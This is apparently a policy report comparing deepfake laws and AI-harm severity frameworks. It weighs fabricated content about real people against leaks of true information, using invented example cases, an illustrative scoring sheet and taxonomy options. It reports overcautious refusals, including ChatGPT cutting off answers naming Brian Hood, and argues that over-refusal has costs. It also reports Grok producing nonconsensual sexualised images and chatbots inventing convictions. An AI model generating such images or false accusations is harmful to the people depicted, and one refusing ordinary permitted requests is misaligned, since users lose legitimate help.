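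A 2024 EU directive on violence against women gives member countries until June 2027 to make it a crime to publish a manipulated image that makes someone appear to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, if they didn't consent and it is likely to cause them serious harm. The directive also covers real images of intimate parts of the body, but for manipulated images it mentions only activities. The student's picture shows her nude and doing nothing, so the directive may not require countries to criminalise publishing it. The preamble describes deepfakes as material that would "falsely appear to other persons to be authentic or truthful", which might give a defendant who prominently labelled the image as fake another argument.

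Countries can go further, and some use very different tests. Italy's 2025 offence carries one to five years in prison for spreading AI-made images, videos or voices that cause someone unjust harm. It isn't limited to sexual content, so it could cover a fake recording of the teacher confessing to hitting a pupil. But the fake must be able to mislead people about whether it is genuine, so an Italian court could reasonably acquit someone who put a large, clear label on a fake nude.

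The table shows how the four sets of rules would apply to four pictures, assuming that someone posts each one publicly without consent. The judgements are estimates because courts have had little chance to interpret the newer wording.

| Picture | TAKE IT DOWN Act | DEFIANCE Act | England and Wales | EU directive (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic nude with "AI-generated" across it | Probably covered | Covered | Probably covered | Doubtful, as it shows no sexual activity |
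| Sexual cartoon | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Obvious cut-and-paste nude | Not covered | Not covered | Arguable | Doubtful |
| Realistic image of a woman in a bikini she never wore | Not covered | Not covered | Uncertain | Not covered |

### Grok's "undressing" images

The kind of picture in the last row became a practical problem at the end of December 2025, when users of X began replying to women's photos and asking Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results in the same thread. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. X first limited the feature to paying users. In mid-January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

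Almost nobody who saw one of these images in its original thread could have thought it was a real photograph, because the thread showed the request and the chatbot's name. A law that depended on deception would hardly have applied to them. But the laws that don't depend on deception also had problems, for other reasons.

The criminal part of the US TAKE IT DOWN Act was already in force, but platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up the removal process, so the 48-hour deadline did not yet bind X. Many of the images also fell outside the Act because a bikini covers the body parts it lists. Pictures of women covered in blood and bruises fell outside it too, unless they were also nude. It was also unclear who had published the images, since users requested them and a company's chatbot posted them. Miers had pointed out in 2025 that the Act doesn't explain how its removal duties apply to AI tools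 that don't host content in the usual sense. California's attorney general opened an investigation under state law. During the scandal, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill whose rule on people who request and receive a forgery would fit Grok's users well, at least for the nude images.

England had the most suitable law, but it wasn't yet in force. In June 2025, Parliament had approved an offence of making or requesting an intimate fake, but ministers brought it into force only after the Grok images caused an outcry. It can't apply to requests that users made in January, so prosecutors have only the older sharing offence for those. English law defines "intimate" more broadly, including images of people whose breasts or buttocks are covered only by underwear. Whether a bikini counts is less certain. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January,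 and the European Commission opened one on 26 January under the EU's Digital Services Act. Both concern whether X did enough to protect people from illegal content. Investigating the platform may be a more realistic way to deal with millions of images than prosecuting users one by one.

### Two laws about fakes in general

The EU's AI Act relies on labelling, the remedy that the DEFIANCE Act's findings dismiss. It requires professionals to disclose their deep fakes, and companies that provide AI systems to make the output detectable as artificial by machines. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The disclosure duty covers fakes of every kind, from a doctored speech to an invented street scene, and a label is a sensible first requirement for most of them.

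According to the AI Act's preamble, meeting the transparency rules doesn't make an AI output lawful. A business that sold perfectly labelled fake nudes would comply with the labelling duty but could still break national criminal law. In 2026 EU lawmakers negotiated an amendment to ban AI systems for making intimate images of people without their consent, which would be unnecessary if a label were an adequate remedy for such images.

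The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* would give every person the right to authorise realistic digital replicas of their voice or appearance, sexual or not. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported its progress on 18 June. The bill expressly rules out the defence that the maker added a disclaimer or disclosed the use of AI, but it excludes replicas in news reports, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody. A label could still help indirectly because the documentary exclusion, for example, usually doesn't apply if the replica creates the false impression that the person really took part.

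The minister's umbrella-tax video would be safe as parody. The colleague who labelled his fake video of the teacher confessing would have a harder time, because he would have to show that a joke about a private person in a staff chat was satire "consistent with the public interest". He might have a better defence in arguing that sharing the video in a staff chat didn't make it available to the public, which the bill requires for an offence. The bill doesn't cover the chatbot's typed answer about the teacher's conviction, because the answer uses neither her voice nor her face.

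These exclusions do not apply if the replica shows sexually explicit conduct. The definition of that phrase comes from federal law on child abuse images, and nudity alone doesn't normally meet it. A satirist's realistic nude of the minister might therefore still qualify as parody under this bill, even though it could be a forgery under the other two.

An individual who broke the NO FAKES Act would owe at least $5,000 for each work, a thirtieth of the DEFIANCE Act's basic award. The comparison is rough, because under either bill a victim could recover actual losses instead if they were higher. The NO FAKES Act also treats a person's likeness as property that they can license and that can pass to their heirs for up to 70 years. It is better suited to a singer whose cloned voice competes with her own recordings than to a student humiliated in a group chat.

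### Removal, satire and free speech

Much of the criticism of the TAKE IT DOWN Act is about its removal process. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argues that the 48-hour deadline is too short for small sites to check a claim, and that the automated filters they will use to find copies often flag lawful material. It also calls the process an invitation for powerful people to get rid of content they dislike. One senator raised a similar worry when the Senate adopted the revised text, according to the Congressional Record (2024).

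The Act gives platforms good reason to remove images before checking whether they are lawful. A platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is protected from claims, but one that leaves an unlawful image up risks action by the Federal Trade Commission. Miers notes that the person who posted the image has no way to object, and that the person who requests removal doesn't have to swear to anything under penalty of perjury.

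Supporters can reply that the Commission may act only if a platform fails to "reasonably comply", and that a moderator can usually recognise a nude picture at a glance. Copyright claims are much harder to judge. But a moderator can't see whether the person consented, so the critics are right that some safeguard is missing. The NO FAKES Act offers a possible model by letting the uploader contest a removal and setting a penalty of at least $25,000 for a knowingly false notice. Its procedure would need changes for intimate images, though. A platform could restore the material about two weeks after an objection unless the person shown had filed a lawsuit, which would be hard for a frightened twenty-year-old to do. A penalty for false requests would deter abuse without putting the picture back online.

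Satire is a harder problem. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself because, he said, nobody got treated worse online. Miers links this remark to a viral AI video of him kissing Elon Musk's feet and fears that such satire could disappear. The video contained nothing that the Act defines as intimate, so a prosecution should fail. A cautious platform might still remove it on request, which is another argument for penalising false requests. The criminal offence seriously threatens only satire that uses realistic nudity. The main protection for that satire is the exception for matters of public concern, a term the Act doesn't define.

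Not all digital rights groups object to liability for labelled fakes. Fight for the Future campaigns for the DEFIANCE Act and argues that its wording protects online speech. The bill has no removal process, and a victim has to persuade a court that a particular person did something wrong. This suggests that much of the dispute is over who decides these cases, and how quickly, rather than whether a label should be a defence.

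It is still unsettled whether the TAKE IT DOWN Act is constitutional. Because the Act restricts speech based on its content, a court might uphold it only if it is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Slade Bond, a lawyer and former Justice Department official, told House members in a memorandum that the Act was "firmly constitutional" (Bond, 2025). That view has some support. According to the Congressional Research Service, the highest courts of six states have upheld similar state laws, though one of those decisions isn't binding on later courts.

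Those six cases, however, involved real intimate images, and a state can easily explain its interest in keeping those private. A labelled forgery reveals nothing true and makes no false claim. A defendant could therefore cite the Hustler case, where Falwell's distress was not enough to win without a false statement of fact. Prosecutors could answer that the student, unlike Falwell, is a private person and that her nude body is not a matter of public concern. That answer looks strong for her but would be weaker for a senator whose face a satirist had put on a realistic naked body.

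## How to weigh fabricated content against true leaks

American law sets the same maximum sentence for publishing an adult's intimate image whether the picture is real or forged. A company that runs a chatbot has no such guide for other content. It may have to decide whether to work first on invented convictions, like the teacher's, or leaked medical records, like the patient's. It could decide that leaks are worse, that fabrications are worse, or that the order shouldn't depend on whether the content is true.

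### The case for putting leaks first

The argument that leaks are worse has three premises:

1. The subject of a false claim can truthfully deny it, but the subject of a leak can't.
2. A correction can undo much of the damage from a falsehood, but nobody can make people forget a true secret.
3. Some true facts put people in physical danger. A violent man who learns his former wife's real address can go there, while an invented address sends him to the wrong house.

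The third premise has some support in *Recommendations for a methodology of the assessment of severity* (2013), a method for scoring data breaches that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, developed with the Greek and German data protection authorities. It gives a supermarket's list of customers' names and phone numbers 1 out of 4 for sensitivity, but gives the same kind of list a 4 if the people on it work undercover for the secret police.

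The first two premises assume that the subject hears about the falsehood and can disprove it. The teacher may never learn what the parent read, and a fake nude is hard to disprove. Falsehoods can be dangerous too. ENISA also gives a 4 to a list of people accused of child abuse, and such an accusation can lead to violence against the accused whether or not it is true.

A narrower claim is that leaks are worse than fabrications when the content and audience are the same. This seems right about the diagnosis but wrong about the conviction. If the patient didn't have bipolar disorder, he could honestly deny it and would have no secret to keep. But if a court really had convicted the teacher of assaulting a pupil, the parent would have a good reason to know, and a false report does the teacher a much greater injustice. Truth makes disclosing a private fact worse but often justifies disclosing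 a public one, so a company can't rank outputs by whether they are true until it knows what they are about.

### The case for putting fabrications first

One argument that fabrications are worse is that anyone can be a target, because a fabrication requires only a name or a photo, whereas a leak requires a recorded secret. A student who never poses for a nude photo can't have one leaked, but a classmate can still make a fake with AI. Li and colleagues analyzed 499 generative AI incidents and found that most of the harm fell on people who had not used the system. An earlier analysis they cite, of 639 incidents involving AI in general, found the opposite.

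The supply of fabrications is also practically unlimited, because a model can keep producing false pictures of a person for as long as users ask, while she has only so many secrets to leak. At the peak of the Grok scandal, by one estimate, the chatbot was making about 6,700 images an hour of people who had not consented. MIT's analysis of the AI Incident Database attributes around half of reported incidents to systems that generate images, voices or video. Finally, the subject of a fabrication has to prove that something did not happen.

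Most of these premises are about how many people fabrications hurt, not how badly they hurt each person. A company that multiplies severity by frequency would count the number of people hurt twice if it also raised the severity rating because of that number. The point about caution is weaker than it looks, since the patient wasn't careless when he told his doctor about his symptoms. The teacher can prove the negative easily enough from the court's records.

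The reply is that a company setting priorities should consider total harm. If each leak did twice as much harm as each fake, but fakes were ten times as common, fakes would do five times as much harm overall. The point about caution also affects who should act, because when people can't protect themselves, only those who build and run the system can protect them. These are good reasons to spend more on preventing fabrications, but they don't show that the student's injury is worse than the patient's.

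### The case for treating truth as one factor

On the third view, a severity rating should measure what happens to the person. True and false content can have the same consequences. A chatbot's guess that someone has bipolar disorder may lead to the same questions from colleagues whether it is right or wrong. When truth does make a difference, it works through factors a rater can score directly, such as whether the subject can deny the claim, so truth doesn't need to determine the severity ranking by itself.

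The best objection is that consequences don't capture everything that is wrong with an act. Betraying a confidence and spreading a lie are different wrongs, even if both victims lose the same job. Several philosophers think that a fake nude wrongs a woman even if she never finds out, and a rating based only on what happens to her would score it zero.

A rater can meet part of this objection by scoring the violation separately from the distress and from whether anyone believes the content. The rest of the objection concerns blame, which matters when a judge sentences the classmate who made the fake but matters less when an engineer decides which product fault to fix first. Whether the content is true also still matters when choosing a remedy.

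This is the most defensible of the three views, but it is hard to apply because someone has to estimate the consequences, and published attempts to do so have had difficulty.

### How published frameworks score severity

Most frameworks measure severity by some mix of how many people a harm affects, how grave it is, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, has a method called HUDERIA for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It considers scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long), reversibility and probability. The guidance suggests that assessors take account of grave harm to a few people as well as mild harm to many. An assessor who followed this couldn't dismiss the student's case because it involves only one person.

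The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) leans the other way. It explains when providers of high-risk AI systems must report a "serious incident" to the authorities. Breaches of fundamental rights count only if they interfere significantly with those rights "on a large scale". The draft doesn't list lost reputation, but it does count serious psychological disease if it stops someone from carrying on with daily life. Even if the image app were a high-risk system, which is doubtful, the student would apparently have to become that ill before her case qualified.

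Of the official schemes, the one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) comes closest to recognising these harms. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for reports, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory field rates severity as hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident or disaster. Another, for harm type, lists reputational and psychological harm separately, and a report can include both. None of the 29 criteria records whether the content was true or carried a label.

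Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) sorts harms into physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy impacts, and weighs each by likelihood, scale, affected populations, duration, causality, technology contribution and mitigation feasibility. The teacher's lost salary would be an economic impact and the student's humiliation a psychological one. The framework doesn't list reputation as a type of impact or truth as a factor. Technology contribution could still separate some cases, because a user needs no AI to type a false accusation, but most people couldn't make a realistic nude without it. Anthropic gives no scores or weights, so outsiders can't tell how the four invented cases would rank.

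#### Scales that don't compare

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* does give scores. An AI model reads the reports of each incident and rates the harm in 13 categories, from negligible to catastrophic. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tracker's original ten categories, which include privacy but not reputation. The tracker later added psychological harm. Mylius doesn't claim that a level in one category equals the same level in another, so a 3 for the patient's privacy and a 3 for the student's distress wouldn't show that the two were equally bad. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a human's, mostly in the categories that depend on judgement. MIT now reports that the model agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but an error of one or two points on a five-point scale could easily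 reverse the order of two cases.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried a similar scale on ten incidents to see which would trigger an international response. One was Grok's mass production of sexual deepfakes. It scored level 3 in several categories but never reached level 4, the threshold for severe harm, because the published descriptions of each level don't cover violated dignity or psychological distress. The scale also had no way to add a 3 in one category to a 3 in another. The case passed the test for severity only after Gomez and colleagues assessed the images together instead of one by one, and judged that millions of them amounted to level 4 or 5. The severe rating therefore seems to have come from their judgement rather than from the scale.

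California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has the same problem, because humiliation would not meet its thresholds however many students suffered it. Gomez and colleagues criticise those thresholds, which are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

#### The one formula that considers truth

ENISA's breach formula is the clearest example of a score that changes with truth. It works as follows:

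> severity = data type × ease of identification + circumstances of the breach

The score for data type runs from 1 to 4, and health data normally scores 4. The score for ease of identification runs from 0.25 to 1. Circumstances such as wide disclosure, harmful alteration or malice add up to half a point each. A total of 4 or more is "very high" and one below 2 is "low".

If the patient's name and appointment details identify him at once, his leaked diagnosis scores 4 × 1 + 0.25 = 4.25, or "very high". The 0.25 reflects the known recipient of the data. If his name were common and nothing else pointed to him, the score would be 4 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.25, or "low". The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, adapted the formula for breaches of its own data. Its *PDB Assessment Methodology* (2023) adds all three factors instead of multiplying the first two, so the easily identified patient gets 2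 + 2 + 0 = 4 out of 6, which is only "medium".

ENISA lets a rater lower the score when the organisation knows that the data is inaccurate. This makes sense for a breach, because old addresses or expired credit cards are of little use to a thief. It makes much less sense for an accusation. ENISA did not design its formula for chatbot inventions, but if a rater applied it to the teacher's conviction, the accusation's sensitivity would be 4, disclosure to the parent would add 0.25, and a false record that nobody corrects would add 0.5, for a total of 4.75. If the rater then cut the sensitivity to 1 because the conviction is false, as ENISA does for expired cards, the total would fall to 1.75. The same output would be rated "very high" or "low" depending on whether the rater thought that being false made it harmless.

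| Scheme | How it rates severity | Place for reputation | Does truth change the rating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perset and colleagues | Five steps, from hazard to disaster | Its own harm type | No |
| European Commission (draft) | Thresholds for health, infrastructure, rights, property and environment | None | No |
| MIT | Five levels in each of 13 categories | None | No |
| Anthropic | Seven factors, without published scores | None | No |
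| Council of Europe | Scale, scope, reversibility, probability | Only through human rights | No |
| ENISA | Data type × identification + circumstances | Among the possible effects of a breach | Yes, in both directions |

Hoffmann and Frase's framework separates tangible from intangible harm but doesn't rank them, because it leaves severity and spread for later versions.

### A rating sheet

The sheet below is an illustration. It has no data behind its numbers, and its purpose is to show which judgements decide the order. It rates seven things:

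- **Belief** is the share of viewers expected to take the content as true or genuine. The rater estimates it twice, with the label and without it.
- **Loss of standing** (0–4) is how much the subject would lose in the eyes of someone who believed it.
- **Physical danger** (0–4) is the risk of violence if people believed it.
- **Distress without belief** (0–4) is the humiliation, violation or loss of control that remains if nobody is fooled.
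- **Audience** is 0 for one person, 1 for a group that knows the subject and 2 for the public.
- **Irreversibility** (0–3) is how hard it would be to put things right.
- **Value of the speech** (0–3) is what the public would lose without it.

The score is belief × (standing + danger), plus distress, audience and irreversibility, minus the value of the speech. A negative total counts as zero.

| | Teacher | Student | Patient | Minister |
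|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief with the label | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Belief without the label | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Loss of standing | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Physical danger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Distress without belief | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Audience | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Irreversibility | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Value of the speech | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Score with the label** | **6.0** | **7.8** | **8.4** | **0** |
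| **Score without the label** | **6.5** | **10.2** | **8.7** | **0** |

For the teacher and the patient, the "label" is the chatbot's general notice about mistakes. The patient gets the highest rating for irreversibility because he can't honestly deny the diagnosis. The student gets a 2 because she can deny the picture is real but copies may survive. The teacher gets a 1 because court records support her.

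With the labels in place, the patient scores highest at 0.8 × 3 + 3 + 0 + 3 = 8.4, and the student is second at 0.2 × 4 + 4 + 1 + 2 = 7.8. If someone crops the label off when reposting the content and nothing else changes, the student's score rises to 10.2, well above the patient's. The teacher's score rises slightly, because a screenshot of the answer leaves out the notice. The minister's score stays at zero, since few people would think much worse of a minister over an umbrella tax.

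The minister's score depends heavily on the joke's content and its value as satire. If the video showed a confession to bribery, rated 4 for loss of standing and 1 for irreversibility, it would score 0.4 with its caption and 3.2 without it. A rater who thought a cropped copy had no value as satire would give it 6.2, almost as high as the teacher's score.

#### How firm the order is

The student ranks above the patient if more than 35% of her classmates believe the labelled picture is real. In the experiments on fake confessions, a specific warning removed only about half of the video's effect. If the label on the student's picture worked no better, 40% of her classmates would believe the picture, and she would rank first even before anyone cropped out the label. But her classmates may well trust the label more than that.

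The ranking also depends on how the ratings are combined. ENISA multiplies where the ICO adds, and the sheet could also multiply by the audience. If a group audience multiplied the harm from belief and distress by 1.5, the labelled picture would score 1.5 × 4.8 + 2 = 9.2 and rank first, with no change to any rating. A company that published only its final ranking would hide this choice.

Truth affects the score even though the sheet doesn't rate it. If the patient's diagnosis were false, he could deny it, so his irreversibility rating would drop from 3 to 2 and his score from 8.4 to 7.4. That difference seems about right for two outputs that use the same words, and it makes truth a modest factor compared with distress or belief.

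Adding points for distress to points for danger could rank a very embarrassing output above one that threatens someone's life. The simplest fix is to put any output with a danger rating of 4 at the top of the list, whatever its total. Gomez and colleagues do something similar for incidents such as help with biological weapons, which trigger an immediate response before anyone rates the harm.

### Three ways to draw the categories

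Ratings help only if people can find the cases. A taxonomy could have a single category for believable falsehoods, or separate categories for defamation, privacy and sexual images, with a tag for whether the content is true. It could also have one category for harm to identifiable people, with fields for whether the content is true and how it is labelled. The table shows where seven cases would go. Three are new: a leaked genuine nude, the colleague's labelled joke video of the teacher confessing, and a chatbot's guess at a diagnosis that happens to be right.

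| Case | Believable falsehoods | Three categories with a truth tag | Harm to identifiable persons, with fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's invented conviction | Included | Defamation; false | Included; false, general notice |
| Student's labelled fake nude | Included | Sexual image; false | Included; false, labelled |
| Patient's leaked diagnosis | Left out | Privacy; true | Included; true |
| Leaked genuine nude | Left out | Privacy and sexual image; true | Included; true |
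| Labelled video of the teacher confessing | Included | No clear place | Included; false, labelled |
| Guess that happens to be right | Left out | Privacy; true, if anyone checks | Included; truth unknown |
| Minister's captioned parody | Included | No clear place | Included; false, labelled |

The single category would produce a count of false content about real people, which existing schemes scatter across several headings. But it would group the student's picture with harmless parody, so the total would be a poor measure of harm. It would also separate the student from a woman whose real nude was leaked, although victims of both kinds of image describe much the same injuries. Because the category would leave out guesses that happen to be true, a developer could overlook part of a fault that produces both falsehoods and leaks.

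Separate categories match the law and the way companies divide their work. A sexual-image team can block the making of fake nudes while another team improves a chatbot's accuracy. But a case can fall between categories. The video of the teacher confessing is labeled, reveals no secret and isn't sexual, so each team could reasonably think another team was responsible for it. Categories can also overlap. Bariach and colleagues point out that one nude likeness can do both sexual and reputational harm, and a leaked genuine nude is a privacy harm as well. If a company adds up its totals for the three categories, it counts the woman pictured twice.

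More detailed lists of harms make this worse. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, published tables for rating AI harms from 1 to 5. The false claim that the teacher was convicted could count as reputation damage or misattribution under psychological injury, as a false accusation under loss of liberty, and as misinformation under manipulation. A rater who scored it in every table it fits would count the same claim three times. SCSP's manipulation table also gives a joint score to misinformation and "malinformation", which is true private information shared maliciously, so users could see a high score without knowing whether the information was false or leaked.

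The third design counts each affected person once. A researcher could then filter the records, for example to find every false, labelled and sexual image. Nobody can do that with the incident data that exists now. This design has three weaknesses of its own:

- The category is very broad, so its total means nothing without severity ratings.
- "Persons" would leave out companies such as Wolf River Electric unless the definition expressly includes them.
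- A fake speech can mislead voters as well as injure the politician shown, and a category about the person would miss the voters. That harm needs a separate entry, which should not count as a second injury to the politician.

It also depends on people filling in the fields. In Perset and colleagues' scheme, 22 of the 29 criteria are optional, and busy people may skip them. The truth and label fields would have to be mandatory, and the truth field would have to allow "unknown" because often nobody can check.

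The third design is the best of the three for incident databases if it also has a field for sexual content. It would need only small changes to the OECD's scheme, which already lists reputational and psychological harm and lets countries make more criteria mandatory. A company could still use the fields to send cases to separate teams.

### The cost of refusing too much

Rating fabricated content too high also does harm, because developers respond to serious risks partly by making models refuse. If invented accusations counted as catastrophic, the safest chatbot would decline to discuss any real person in connection with a crime. It could not summarise a trial, help a biographer with a corrupt official's career, or write a novel in which a real president takes a bribe. People with something to hide would gain most, since the chatbot would withhold accurate stories about them as well as false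 ones.

In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write certain names, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had complained about a false claim it made about him. The block prevented the chatbot from repeating that claim, but also from saying that Hood had in fact helped expose a bribery scandal. It also cut off answers about anyone else named Brian Hood.

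Suppose that users send a company's chatbot 10,000 questions about named people and crimes, and 100 of the answers would contain a false accusation. A filter stops 90 of those 100, but also blocks 5% of the 9,900 harmless answers, which is 495. That is 5.5 needless refusals for every false accusation prevented (495 ÷ 90), so the filter is worth having if a false accusation does more than 5.5 times as much harm as a needless refusal. If the true ratio were 3 but the company rated it at 10, it would install a filter that does more harm than good.

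Few requests for realistic nudes of identifiable people are harmless, though an artist might have a willing model. If 100 out of 10,000 were harmless, refusing them all would block one harmless request for every 99 harmful ones. Refusal is therefore a much better rule for fake nudes than for accusations, even if the two harms have the same severity rating.

Published evidence on unnecessary refusals is thin. Anthropic says in general terms that models trained to be more helpful may also share harmful information, while models that put too much weight on harmlessness may withhold information even when a request is innocent. It reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals after the company encouraged safe, helpful answers to ambiguous requests. That shows a company can cut refusals substantially without, by its own account, weakening its safeguards.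 But Anthropic gives no starting rate, and the figure covers requests of every kind, so it doesn't show how often a model refuses satire, fiction or biography about real people.

Developers also have options between refusing and answering freely. When the parent asks about the teacher, a chatbot with web access could look for a court record and either link to it or say that it found none. That would protect the teacher without keeping true convictions from people who need to know about them. A video generator could make the minister's parody but write the caption across the middle of the picture, where cropping it out would ruin the clip.
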